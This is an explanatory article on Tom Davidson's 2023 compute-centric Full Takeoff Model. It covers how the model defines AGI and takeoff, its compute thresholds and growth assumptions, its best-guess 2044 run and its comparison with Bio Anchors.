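# Arrival dates and takeoff durations in Open Philanthropy's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model

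## What the model forecasts, and the terms it uses

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a noticeable share of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. The Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a computer simulation of AI investment, AI research and economic output, forecasts when this period ends (the arrival date) and how long it lasts (the takeoff duration). Tom Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also did its own research on advanced AI. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) put the median arrival date, when AI could first automate all cognitive work, at 2043. He put the median takeoff duration, starting from AI that could automate a fifth of that work, at about three years.

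Both figures are medians from a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges that Davidson set. Half of the simulations fall on either side of a median. The best-guess run is a separate, single simulation with every input at Davidson's central value. Subtracting the three-year median duration from 2043 gives only a rough estimate, 2040, of when AI could automate a fifth of cognitive work. The median duration leaves out every simulation in which full automation fails to arrive by 2100, and the simulation with the middle date need not be the one with the middle duration.

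The report is mostly about the duration of takeoff. If takeoff is short, governments and AI developers have less time to react to clear evidence of danger, and safety researchers have less time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used "takeoff" for a later period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks disagreements about takeoff depend more on how long AI is hugely useful but still below human level.

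### Where the model came from

Davidson (2023) announced a draft of the report on 23 January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and the report followed on 27 June under nearly the same title. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, programmed the model, ran the simulations and built a public website around them. The site includes a playground where anyone can change the inputs and see the resulting dates and durations. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, as it announced on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and its new site hosts the report with a note that some of the content may be out of date.

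Davidson started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that forecast when AI would transform the economy. Davidson's January post reduces it to three factors. The first is the compute requirement, which is the amount of arithmetic needed to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows this figure, so Cotra spread her probability over a very wide range, guided by comparisons to brains and evolution, and left some probability that no amount would be enough. The second is algorithmic progress, which cuts the requirement by about half every two to three years. The third is the size of the largest training run, which grows as chips improve and developers spend more. The forecast is the year in which the largest run becomes big enough to meet the reduced requirement.

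One of Davidson's two large changes to Bio Anchors was to make the pace of progress in algorithms and chips depend on research spending. In Bio Anchors, both improve at a steady pace regardless of spending. The FTM instead uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which more research brings more progress, but each doubling of quality takes more research than the last. For algorithms, the key setting is the returns to software R&D, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson's best guess is 1.25, so doubling cumulative research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient.

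He also let AI do part of the research before it can do all of it. In the simulation, AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up progress on both. It also raises economic output, which pays for bigger training runs. More capable AI then arrives sooner and takes over more of the research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on Epoch AI's site, traces this part of the model to growth economics, particularly work on automation by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Bio Anchors has no such loop, which is a large part of why its median date, 2053, is a decade later.

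### Which tasks count, and for how much

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and much manual work. In Davidson's example of a plumber, looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next are all cognitive tasks, and only the purely physical labour is not. Davidson defines tasks as the smallest steps of a job, so that AI either can or cannot do each one. "Give medical advice", for example, contains many tasks.

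*Takeoff speeds report*, the full text, weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020: each person's hours on the task times their hourly pay, summed over everyone and divided by total earnings. An accountant on $40 an hour who spends ten hours a week on email adds $400 a week to the total for email, while a receptionist on $15 an hour who spends the same time adds $150. So "20% of cognitive tasks" means tasks that brought in 20% of the pay, whether a few highly paid tasks or many low-paid ones. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since new ones keep appearing, partly because of AI. Holding the weights at 2020 still gives the percentages a constant meaning.

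In the definitions, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing the workflows that its use requires, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Suppose an AI writes good presentations, but only from a plan in a special format. It can readily write a firm's presentations if the firm could set up a way to produce such plans in six months and save money by doing so, but not if the firm would first have to spend three years reorganising itself.

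AI can readily automate a task only if it meets that test and there is enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does the task. Suppose people write a billion emails a day. One copy of a capable AI is enough to show that AI can perform the task, but AI can readily automate it only when the world's computers could run enough copies to write more than a billion equally useful emails a day.

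Davidson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many narrow ones together. A single copy is enough to meet this definition. The arrival date is the first year in which AI could readily automate all of these tasks in the general economy, which also requires enough chips to run the many copies needed. This requirement seldom causes much delay in the simulations, because the computers that can train AGI can usually run an enormous number of copies of it. It matters more if AGI needs little compute to train, since the world might then have AGI before it has enough chips to run it everywhere.

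### Compute and the distance still to go

The model measures difficulty in computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses. The notation 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

The AGI training requirement is the amount of computation that would have sufficed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, if experts had also had two to five years to experiment at that scale. Davidson's best guess is 1e36 FLOP. He started with the Bio Anchors median of 1e35, which is for AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, and multiplied it by ten because he considered AGI harder. The largest training run by mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, roughly 11.5 orders of magnitude less. A good AI chip then performed about 1e14 FLOP a second and rented for about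 a dollar an hour. At that price, 1e36 FLOP would have cost around 28,000 times annual world economic output.

In the model, nobody has to pay such a bill, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Effective compute is physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of 2020. If algorithms became ten times as efficient as in 2020, a run of 1e30 physical FLOP would count as 1e31 effective FLOP. This definition makes the substantial assumption that every improvement in algorithms is equivalent to having more computation, so that AGI comes from scaling up and refining present methods and needs no new kind of AI.

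The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, from 1e32 effective FLOP for the 20% level to 1e36 for AGI, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. The model interpolates the compute requirements for levels in between.

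Wake-up is when companies and governments realize how much AI is worth and start investing accordingly. Davidson sets it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year, although a footnote in the copy Open Philanthropy first published still has 3%. After wake-up, investment in the model grows faster. For example, the people and equipment used in chip research grow by about 17% a year instead of about 4%. Real investors would presumably respond gradually, and Davidson calls his investment assumptions "hacky".

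### What AI could do and what people use it for

Both headline numbers concern what AI could do. The endpoint is when AI could readily automate every cognitive task, even if employers have handed over very few of them. Davidson calls the growth in these abilities "capabilities takeoff." He uses "impact takeoff" for the speed at which AI changes the economy or any other part of life.

Davidson considered using impact as the main measure. Economic growth is easy to observe, and one candidate was the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 30%. But output can trail far behind capability. Regulators may forbid uses that would work, and building a house needs physical inputs that thinking can't replace. Forecasting output therefore requires everything that forecasting capability does, plus guesses about law, equipment and how hard it is to fit AI into existing firms. The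 right guesses would also differ between fields, since rules that keep AI out of hospitals may not keep it out of software research.

So Davidson trusts the capability forecasts more, even though he thinks impact is probably the more important question. He admits that the capability measures are hard to track and might turn out to be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". This seems a fair worry, since no statistical office counts the share of tasks that firms could hand to AI within a year, and people could disagree even in hindsight about when that share passed 20%.

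In the January post Davidson distinguished what AI could do from how widely it would be used. He guessed that, if AI does what its developers intend, its actual use would grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% in about ten years. New technologies such as computers and the internet have typically taken decades to visibly affect growth. Workers and organisations that stand to lose will resist, and many people will be reluctant to let machines make important decisions. He was not confident in this estimate, because a developer might keep its best systems for its own research until they were superhuman and only then release them, so that the effects came late and all at once.

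The two kinds of takeoff are also linked in the model. AI accelerates research in the simulation only once people use it for research, and the FTM assumes they do so without delay. Davidson expects the real delays in AI research and chip production to be small, because neither deals directly with the public and so both face fewer rules and fewer distrustful customers. If the delays are larger than he expects, the model's arrival date is too early even as a forecast of capability.

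### Why the takeoff starts at 20%

Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thinks 5% would be too low, because one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for it. Starting at 50% would be too late, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then and the measurement would miss much of the period he wants to time.

World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to labour. AI at the starting point could readily automate 20% of that $50 trillion of work, which could add about $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable. This figure is a little high because many jobs include physical labour that such AI would not do, but it may also be an underestimate, since AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced and would speed up technical progress generally. The estimates Davidson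 found in 2023 put the whole AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, automating 1% of tasks would be worth $500 billion a year, so he concluded that the AI of the time could not readily automate even 1%.

The takeoff duration depends on where takeoff is defined to start. With a start at 10%, the same simulations would give a longer takeoff and the same arrival date, so a duration from the FTM is comparable with another estimate only if both use the same starting point.

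## How one run of the model produces a date and a duration

A run of the FTM is a long series of small time steps. Each step starts from a set of quantities, such as the efficiency of algorithms, the price of computation, the size of the world economy and the number of people in AI research. The simulation uses these to calculate what AI could do, what the economy and the research laboratories would produce with that AI, and the value of each quantity at the start of the next step. The arrival date is an output of the run. It is the first step with enough effective compute, so it depends on the thresholds and on how fast everything grows.

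### One time step

A step begins with the size of the largest training run, which Davidson writes as a product of three factors:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software is the efficiency of algorithms, and FLOP per dollar is how much computation chips provide for each dollar spent. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020 and a developer spends $1 billion on a training run at 1e18 FLOP per dollar, the run uses 1e27 FLOP, which counts as 1e28 effective FLOP.

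A curve then gives the share of cognitive tasks that AI could perform after a training run of that size. The simulation also checks whether the world has enough computing power to put AI on those tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, doing the most demanding task at a human pace takes 1e17 effective FLOP per second, and tasks around the 20% mark take 1e15. Davidson guesses that an AI would do six times as much ordinary work as a person, with a factor of three for needing no rest and a factor of two for better motivation. For research he multiplies this by another ten, because an AI could think much faster. A task counts as automated once AI does so much of it that the people who used to do it would earn more doing something else. In the model, they switch immediately and divide their time evenly among the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

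Three equations then calculate the output of ordinary goods and services, research on chips, and research on algorithms. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives all three the same form, a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function, which economists use when an output needs several inputs that can only partly replace one another. The inputs are capital, human labour, the effective compute that runs AI, the share of tasks that AI has taken over, and the general level of technology. The first equation gives world economic output, part of which pays for new capital and new chips. Output from the research equations raises FLOP per dollar and improves software.

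Population and the general level of technology follow fixed paths in the model, so AI speeds up research only on chips and algorithms. Davidson expects that including other research would make takeoff faster. The effect might be small, because more research takes years to raise output, whereas more production raises it immediately.

The world's computing power next year is this year's plus whatever the year's spending on chips buys at the new price. An improved chip design therefore helps only as factories produce the new chips, while an improved algorithm can run on every existing chip immediately.

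The 20% milestone is the first time step at which the largest training run has passed 1e32 effective FLOP and the world can run enough AI copies to do a fifth of all cognitive work. The arrival date is the first step at which the largest training run has passed 1e36 effective FLOP and the world can run enough copies to do all cognitive work. The takeoff duration is the time between these two steps.

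The model also has a setting that lets AI automate a task before the largest training run reaches the task's threshold. AI often does better when it works on a problem for longer, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to mathematics problems and picking one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. With his central inputs, Davidson calculates that the world could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time it trained one, so there would be spare computing power for this technique long before AGI was trained. He thinks the technique could reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

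### From compute to a share of tasks

Two inputs fix the whole curve between compute and tasks. One is the AGI training requirement of 1e36 FLOP, and the other is the effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs, which puts the 20% mark at 1e32. The code divides the gap into seven equal parts and places every other point by counting parts down from the top. The 50% mark is four parts below AGI, the 20% mark seven, the 10% mark eight and a half, the 5% mark nine and a half, and the bottom of the curve ten and a half. With the best-guess inputs, each part is four-sevenths of an OOM, which gives these thresholds:

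| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective FLOP in the largest run |
|---|---|
| Start of the curve | 1e30 |
| 5% | about 4e30 |
| 10% | about 1.4e31 |
| 20% | 1e32 |
| 50% | about 5e33 |
| 100% | 1e36 |

Each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute unlocks more tasks than the one before. When AI can perform between 10% and 20% of tasks, an OOM adds about 12 percentage points, and above 50% it adds about 22. Davidson thinks this pattern is very likely because recent OOMs seemed to have unlocked very few tasks.

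The stretch below 20%, which he describes as running from about 1%, is half as wide as the stretch above it. His best guess in *Takeoff speeds report* is that the lower stretch is at least as wide as the upper one, but he narrowed it to avoid a contradiction. Suppose that AGI took only 1e30 FLOP and the gap was 4 OOMs. An equally wide lower stretch would put the 1% mark at about 1e22 FLOP, far below the 3e24 that developers had already used by 2022. AI would then already have been able to do well over 1% of tasks, but its revenues gave no sign of this.

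Because one number sets the width of both stretches, widening the gap while keeping the AGI requirement fixed lowers the 20% mark, and lowers the wake-up threshold even more. In the best-guess curve, wake-up at 6% falls a little above 4e30 FLOP, about 1.3 OOMs below the start of takeoff.

The 4-OOM gap is a compromise between several weak pieces of evidence. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of tasks to performing all of them, a gap of about 5 OOMs. Extrapolations of how language models improve with size had them solving some language benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and he expects real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do, which would widen the gap. The gap would be more than 5 OOMs if AI could learn easy tasks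 from attempts lasting seconds but needed months-long attempts to learn the hardest ones.

A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and intelligence, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so a tenfold larger one would add about 110. That would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155, which he thinks is enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times the training compute, so the comparison gives 2 OOMs. An obvious weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that machines can be far ahead on some tasks and hopeless at others, which widens the gap. For example, calculators have multiplied seven-digit numbers for decades, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally.

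The difficulty of automating only part of a job pushes the other way. If firms have to reorganise their work before an AI can do half of it, they may not find this worthwhile until the AI is nearly good enough to do all of it. Davidson combined these considerations using both intuition and a rough weighted average, and the result could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### How fast spending and research grow

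Davidson calls his growth estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The rates are continuous, so a quantity growing at 22% a year is multiplied by e^0.22, or about 1.25, each year and doubles in a little over three years. He uses continuous rates because the growth rate of a product is then the sum of its factors' growth rates.

Spending on the largest training run equals world spending on chips multiplied by the share of the world's chips used in that run. After wake-up, world spending on chips grows at about 22% a year. Davidson argues that by then developers would buy almost any number of chips at current prices, so the limit is how fast factories can expand. To estimate that rate, he looked at industries in a similar position. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many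 of the most advanced chips, grew at 14% to 29% a year, and a chip factory takes two to five years to build. He reduced each comparison to a plausible range and averaged the midpoints. The growth stops if the world spends a tenth of its output on computation, although simulations usually reach AGI first.

The share of the world's chips used in the largest run can grow much faster, because a developer can buy or rent chips that already exist. Davidson assumes this share roughly triples each year after wake-up until it reaches a cap. *Takeoff speeds report* sets the cap at about a tenth of what the world's chips could compute in a year, for example 30% of them running for four months. In 2022 the largest run was three to four OOMs below that cap. Davidson expected the gap to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030, as spending on the largest run grew about 400-fold and the supply of suitable chips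 only about fivefold.

His figures for the speed are not quite consistent. Threefold a year is a continuous rate of 110%, which he also derives in the full text from a guess of one order of magnitude every two years. But when he adds up the growth rates, he uses 72% or 75%, which is only about a doubling each year.

Chip research, which raises FLOP per dollar, grows at about 17% a year after wake-up, close to the growth of US defence research in the 1950s (15%) and of research spending at the chip designer NVIDIA from 2016 to 2021 (19%). To estimate how much this research raises FLOP per dollar, Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by that of cumulative research spending. From 2006 to 2022, FLOP per dollar for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI, grew at 28% a year while cumulative spending grew at 5.4%. The ratio is 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative research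 produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For chips in general, the ratio was 7.1 from 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 from 2008 to 2018. In the FTM, the ratio falls steadily towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

Multiplying 17% by 5.2 suggests that FLOP per dollar would grow at 88% a year after wake-up, but growth takes many years to reach that rate. FLOP per dollar depends on all the research done so far, and a change in this year's spending barely moves that total at first. If spending has grown at 5% a year for a long time, the total equals about 20 years of current spending. If spending growth then jumps to 17%, the total is still growing at only about 10% a year eight years later. Davidson worries that this makes the model too slow, since spending might well jump at wake-up before settling into steady growth.

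Research on algorithms follows the same rule, with less reliable data. Its inputs grow at about 20% a year before wake-up and 25% after. Davidson measured results using OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, a rate of 52% a year. The economist Tamay Besiroglu estimated that research inputs in computer vision grew at about 20%, so each doubling of research seemed to bring about 2.5 doublings of efficiency. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Bio Anchors, where Cotra argued that researchers improve faster on a test they can run repeatedly than on something nobody has built. At 1.25, software grows at about 31% a year after wake-up.

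### The takeoff without help from AI

These rules are enough for a rough takeoff calculation in which AI never does any useful work. It needs one more conversion. A tenfold increase is a continuous growth of 230%, so dividing a yearly rate by 230% gives OOMs per year. The rates for the first years after wake-up, and the averages for the years when the share of chips has stopped rising, are:

| Yearly growth of | While the share of chips rises | After it reaches the cap |
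|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% | 22% |
| Share of chips in the largest run | 75% | 0% |
| FLOP per dollar | 26% | about 40% |
| Software | 31% | 31% |
| Total | 154% | 93% |
| Total in OOMs per year | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |

The rule for cumulative research gives the 40% as an average over the first eight years after wake-up, starting from spending that had been growing at 5%. The totals match Davidson's figures of about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later.

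Davidson assumes the share of chips can rise by only one OOM, so crossing the 4-OOM gap takes longer than it would at a constant 0.7 OOMs a year. The other factors must supply the remaining three OOMs at 0.4 a year, which takes seven and a half years, or about 8 in his rounding. The average speed over the whole gap is about 0.5 OOMs a year.

With a gap of 2 OOMs, the rising share covers one OOM and the other factors need to cover only one more. That takes two and a half years, or about three if the share grows at 75%, since it then needs three years to rise tenfold. So halving the gap cuts the duration by well over half. If the share had room to rise by two OOMs instead of one, a single buyer could in principle cross a 2-OOM gap by spending more. Davidson imagines a developer buying most of a year's output from TSMC or NVIDIA and training a system with 100 times as much compute as any before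 it. Counter-intuitively, he notes, developers who scale up their training runs early, while AI is still weak, use up this room and make a sudden takeoff later less likely. But he also sees arguments against scaling up early, since it could bring on wake-up and AGI sooner and leave less time for safety work.

The calculation probably overstates how much the rising share of chips speeds up takeoff. It counts the full tenfold rise as happening during takeoff, although in the best-guess curve wake-up comes 1.3 OOMs before takeoff starts. At 0.7 OOMs a year, that is nearly two years, in which the share could complete more than half of its rise. This may partly explain why takeoff lasts about 12 years instead of 8 in the full simulation with the effects of automation switched off.

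### How automation multiplies output

AI that can do half of all tasks raises output in two ways. First, people can move all their time to the other half and do twice as much of it. If AI at least matches what people used to produce on its half, total output doubles. Second, because running more copies is cheap, AI can produce far more on its half than people ever did. How much this extra output helps depends on how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

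If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited copies of AI, it rises by at most 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 + 1/(−ρ), where ρ (rho) is the bottleneck setting. When ρ is very negative, the tasks that people still do limit output, so the exponent is close to 1 and extra AI adds almost nothing. When ρ is close to zero, the exponent is very large. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

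| Share of tasks AI automates | Smallest multiplier, 1/(1 − x) | Largest multiplier, 1/(1 − x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Automation raises output more in its later stages. Automating the first 20% of tasks at most doubles output, while going from 50% to 75% can multiply it by eight. Where a run falls between the two limits depends on how many copies of AI are working. The share of the world's compute that runs AI for algorithm research rises quickly after wake-up to a cap, which is about 20% in Davidson's summary and 10% in the full text. Algorithm research therefore tends towards the high end of its range.

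The multipliers apply to research as well as to economic output, and they multiply human effort. If growing investment has doubled the human effort in chip research and AI doubles what that effort achieves, total research input is four times as large. However, the effect on progress fades if automation stops advancing. If cumulative software research is growing at 25% a year and AI suddenly doubles the research done each year, the total starts growing at 50% a year, and software at about 63% instead of 31%. As the total gets larger, the same yearly effort adds proportionally less to it, so growth slows again.

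The full model also limits the multiplier because machines and buildings do a fixed share of the work in the economy and in chip research, and neither people nor AI can replace them. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGI, with no additional machines or buildings, would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In algorithm research, the limit comes from the computing power available for experiments. He calls his estimates of these limits a wild guess too, and the evidence he offers for them is thin.

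### Where AI starts to outweigh people

Because software is a factor in effective compute, better algorithms help AI research in two ways. They increase the effective compute of the largest training run, so AI can do more tasks, including more of the work of improving algorithms. They also let the same chips run more copies of existing AI, so more AI workers are available for each automated task. Both effects increase research on algorithms, which improves the algorithms further. Cheaper chips start the same two loops, after a delay while factories make them.

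The loops matter little while AI does only a few tasks. To see when they take over, Davidson uses a simplified version of the research equation, without bottlenecks:

research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The growth rate of research input is (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C.

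He assumes effective compute grows at about 100% a year, or 2.7-fold, although *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of the model, uses about 12-fold. AI's contribution is then f × 100%. After wake-up, human effort in algorithm research grows at 25%, so AI contributes as much as humans do once f reaches 0.25. The threshold is almost the same for chip research. Human effort grows more slowly there, at 17%, but equipment accounts for 30% of the work and AI cannot take over that part. AI's contribution is therefore 0.7 × f × 100%, which passes 17% at about a quarter of tasks.

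The 25% threshold leaves out two effects. Human researchers do a shrinking part of the work as f rises, so their growth counts for less, which alone would lower the threshold to 20%. Bottlenecks raise it, because tasks that AI does in abundance become less important to the result. Davidson thinks a realistic figure is about 35%. Either way, AI overtakes people early in the takeoff, or even before it starts, because the FTM makes research tasks somewhat easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already have automated, say, 40% of those in research.

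AI takes longer to speed up spending on chips. Equipment accounts for half of economic output in this version of the model, so AI adds 0.5 × f × 100% to growth. That exceeds the 22% growth of human investment only once f reaches about 0.45. The model adds any extra economic growth to the growth of chip spending, so if world output grows at 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. Davidson considers this conservative, because AI would probably be used to make more chips before it is used across the whole economy.

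As f approaches 1, algorithm research relies almost entirely on AI, and progress can accelerate even without new chips. Whether it does depends on the returns to software R&D. At the best guess of 1.25, doubling cumulative research lets the same chips run about 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 84% of the time. If returns were exactly 1, each doubling would take as long as the last, and if they were below 1, each would take longer. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at roughly 65%. Returns may have fallen by then, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the AI researchers.

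No simple formula gives the duration once these loops are running, so Davidson had to simulate them. In his simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. He makes a rougher estimate by hand in a set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, where effective compute grows by about 1.3 OOMs a year during takeoff. Better algorithms contribute 0.8 of that, more spending 0.3 and cheaper computation 0.2. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 OOMs takes just under three years to cross.

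## The best-guess run and the report's other scenarios

In the best-guess run, Davidson reports, takeoff lasts about 5 years and AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044.

### From wake-up to full automation

Subtracting 5 years from 2044 puts the start of takeoff, at 20% of tasks, in about 2039. This subtraction is more reliable than subtracting the medians of the 10,000 simulations, because both figures come from the same set of inputs. Wake-up should come about two years before takeoff starts, since it lies about 1.3 OOMs below the 20% mark on the best-guess curve, and the largest training run grows by roughly 0.7 OOMs a year just after wake-up.

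| Event in the best-guess run | Effective FLOP in the largest run | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up (6% of tasks) | about 5e30 | 2037 |
| Takeoff starts (20%) | 1e32 | 2039 |
| Full automation (100%) | 1e36 | 2044 |

Only the last date is Davidson's own. The other two come from the arithmetic above and could be off by a year or more.

In *Takeoff speeds report*, progress is slow in the years before wake-up. Developers spend far more on the largest run during the 2020s, but from 2030 until wake-up that run can grow only as fast as the world's total computing power. FLOP per dollar also grows more slowly than it used to. Annual spending on chip research once grew about 10% a year and now grows about 4%, so growth in cumulative spending keeps slowing, and growth in FLOP per dollar slows with it. Davidson suspects that this part of the forecast is too cautious, because research aimed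 only at AI chips is probably growing faster than chip research as a whole.

During takeoff, the largest training run grows by 4 OOMs in 5 years, an average of about sixfold a year. With automation switched off, the same growth takes about 12 years, and the largest training run only about doubles each year. Most of the speedup comes towards the end. In the playground's graph, the software line goes "almost vertical" as AGI approaches, and the hardware line also steepens.

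*Takeoff speeds report* explains the shape of the software line with a rough calculation. Davidson guesses that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of algorithms every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AGI exists, and so will take 4 million researcher-years. He also supposes that a developer trains AGI with 1e32 effective FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same computers to run it. If one copy needs 1e16 FLOP a second to match a person, the developer can run 100 million AI researchers. Dividing 4 million by 100 million gives about two weeks for the first doubling, although Davidson puts it at about a month.

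Most of these assumptions are cautious. AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train in the best-guess run, and a developer with that much computing power could run far more copies than assumed. Davidson also leaves out the advantages of workers who never sleep and can think faster than people. But the calculation omits the computing power the new researchers would need for experiments, which may well become the limit when a doubling takes only weeks.

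Chip progress could accelerate in a similar way. Progress speeds up further progress if the returns to chip research, multiplied by the share of the work that AI can take over, exceed 1. The central values are about 5 for returns and 70% for the share, which give about 3.5, though returns may have fallen a long way by the time AGI arrives. Factories also have to make the new chips, which delays the effect.

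Davidson therefore expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI, unless developers deliberately slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically every cognitive task. He says it could be delayed if software progress has become much harder, if training runs still take months, or if AGI takes so little compute to train (less than 1e28 FLOP) that it might arrive when the world has too few chips to run many copies. Even with these obstacles, he thinks a year would probably be enough.

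World output also accelerates in the run. In the simplified equation for AI's contribution to growth, automating 60% of tasks adds 30 percentage points a year, while total growth is now about 3%. With bottlenecks, more than 60% of tasks would have to be automated to add that much. Davidson says the run's output growth rates are very probably too high, because the model has no delays in putting AI to use. The 2044 date is more trustworthy, since such delays affect it less.

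### Why some people quote 2040

People who leave the playground at its default settings usually quote an arrival date of about 2040, four years before the 2044 date in Davidson's table. The likely reason is a setting that lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. After the table, Davidson writes that including this trade-off brings the best-guess dates forward by about 5 years, which would move 2044 to 2039.

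Differences between versions of the model may also contribute to the discrepancy. A development copy of *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median arrival date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's published medians are 2043 and 2.9 years. Neither Davidson's summary nor Epoch AI's page introducing the playground states which settings produced which date, so the explanation is unconfirmed. Anyone who cites the best-guess run should say whether the date comes from the table or the playground.

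### Three cases and the matching Bio Anchors dates

Davidson's table compares the 2044 run with an easier and a harder case, and with the year in which Bio Anchors would predict transformative AI for the same training requirement. The column for the 20% mark can be calculated from the first two columns.

| AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | 20% mark (effective FLOP) | Bio Anchors date | FTM date |
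|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 1e30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 1e32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 1e33 | 2062 | 2050 |

The FTM's dates are 5, 6 and 12 years earlier. Davidson lists the last difference as 8 years, which does not match the dates beside it, so either that figure or one of the two dates must be wrong.

The gap widens with the training requirement because Davidson thinks the two are correlated. A requirement of only 1e30 FLOP leaves little room above the AI of 2022, so he would guess a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs. A requirement of 1e38 FLOP or more suggests that the hardest tasks take very long attempts to learn, so he would guess 5 to 6 OOMs.

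This pairing explains why the arrival date moves by only 12 years from the first case to the third, even though the training requirement rises a millionfold. The thresholds for partial automation rise much less than the requirement. Scaling the best-guess curve to each gap puts wake-up at roughly 1e29 effective FLOP in the first case, 5e30 in the second and 1e31 in the third. So the training requirement for AGI is a thousand times higher in the third case than in the second, but investors wake up after a training run only about twice as large. By the time training runs in the third case approach the AGI requirement, there have been years of faster spending and of AI doing research.

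The dates would spread out much more if the gap stayed narrow. With a requirement of 1e39 and a gap of 2 OOMs, the same curve would put wake-up at about 2e36 effective FLOP, which is more than it takes to train AGI in the best-guess run. Davidson therefore thinks that AGI will probably fail to arrive by 2060 only if the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow, and working on the model raised his own probability of AGI by that year. He allows for exceptions, such as returns to research so poor that the world does not reach even the lower thresholds in time.

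Davidson attributes about 6 years of the difference from Bio Anchors to AI's contribution to its own development before AGI arrives, and about 2 more to faster growth in spending. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches about $200 billion, then grows at 3% a year. In the FTM, it keeps doubling about every three years after the share of chips has reached its cap, up to a limit of about 1% of world output, or $1 trillion today. The two effects add up to 8 years, more than the 6-year difference in the middle row, because the FTM also has features that delay AGI. The slowdown in chip progress before wake-up is presumably one of them, since in Bio Anchors FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years until it nears a maximum.

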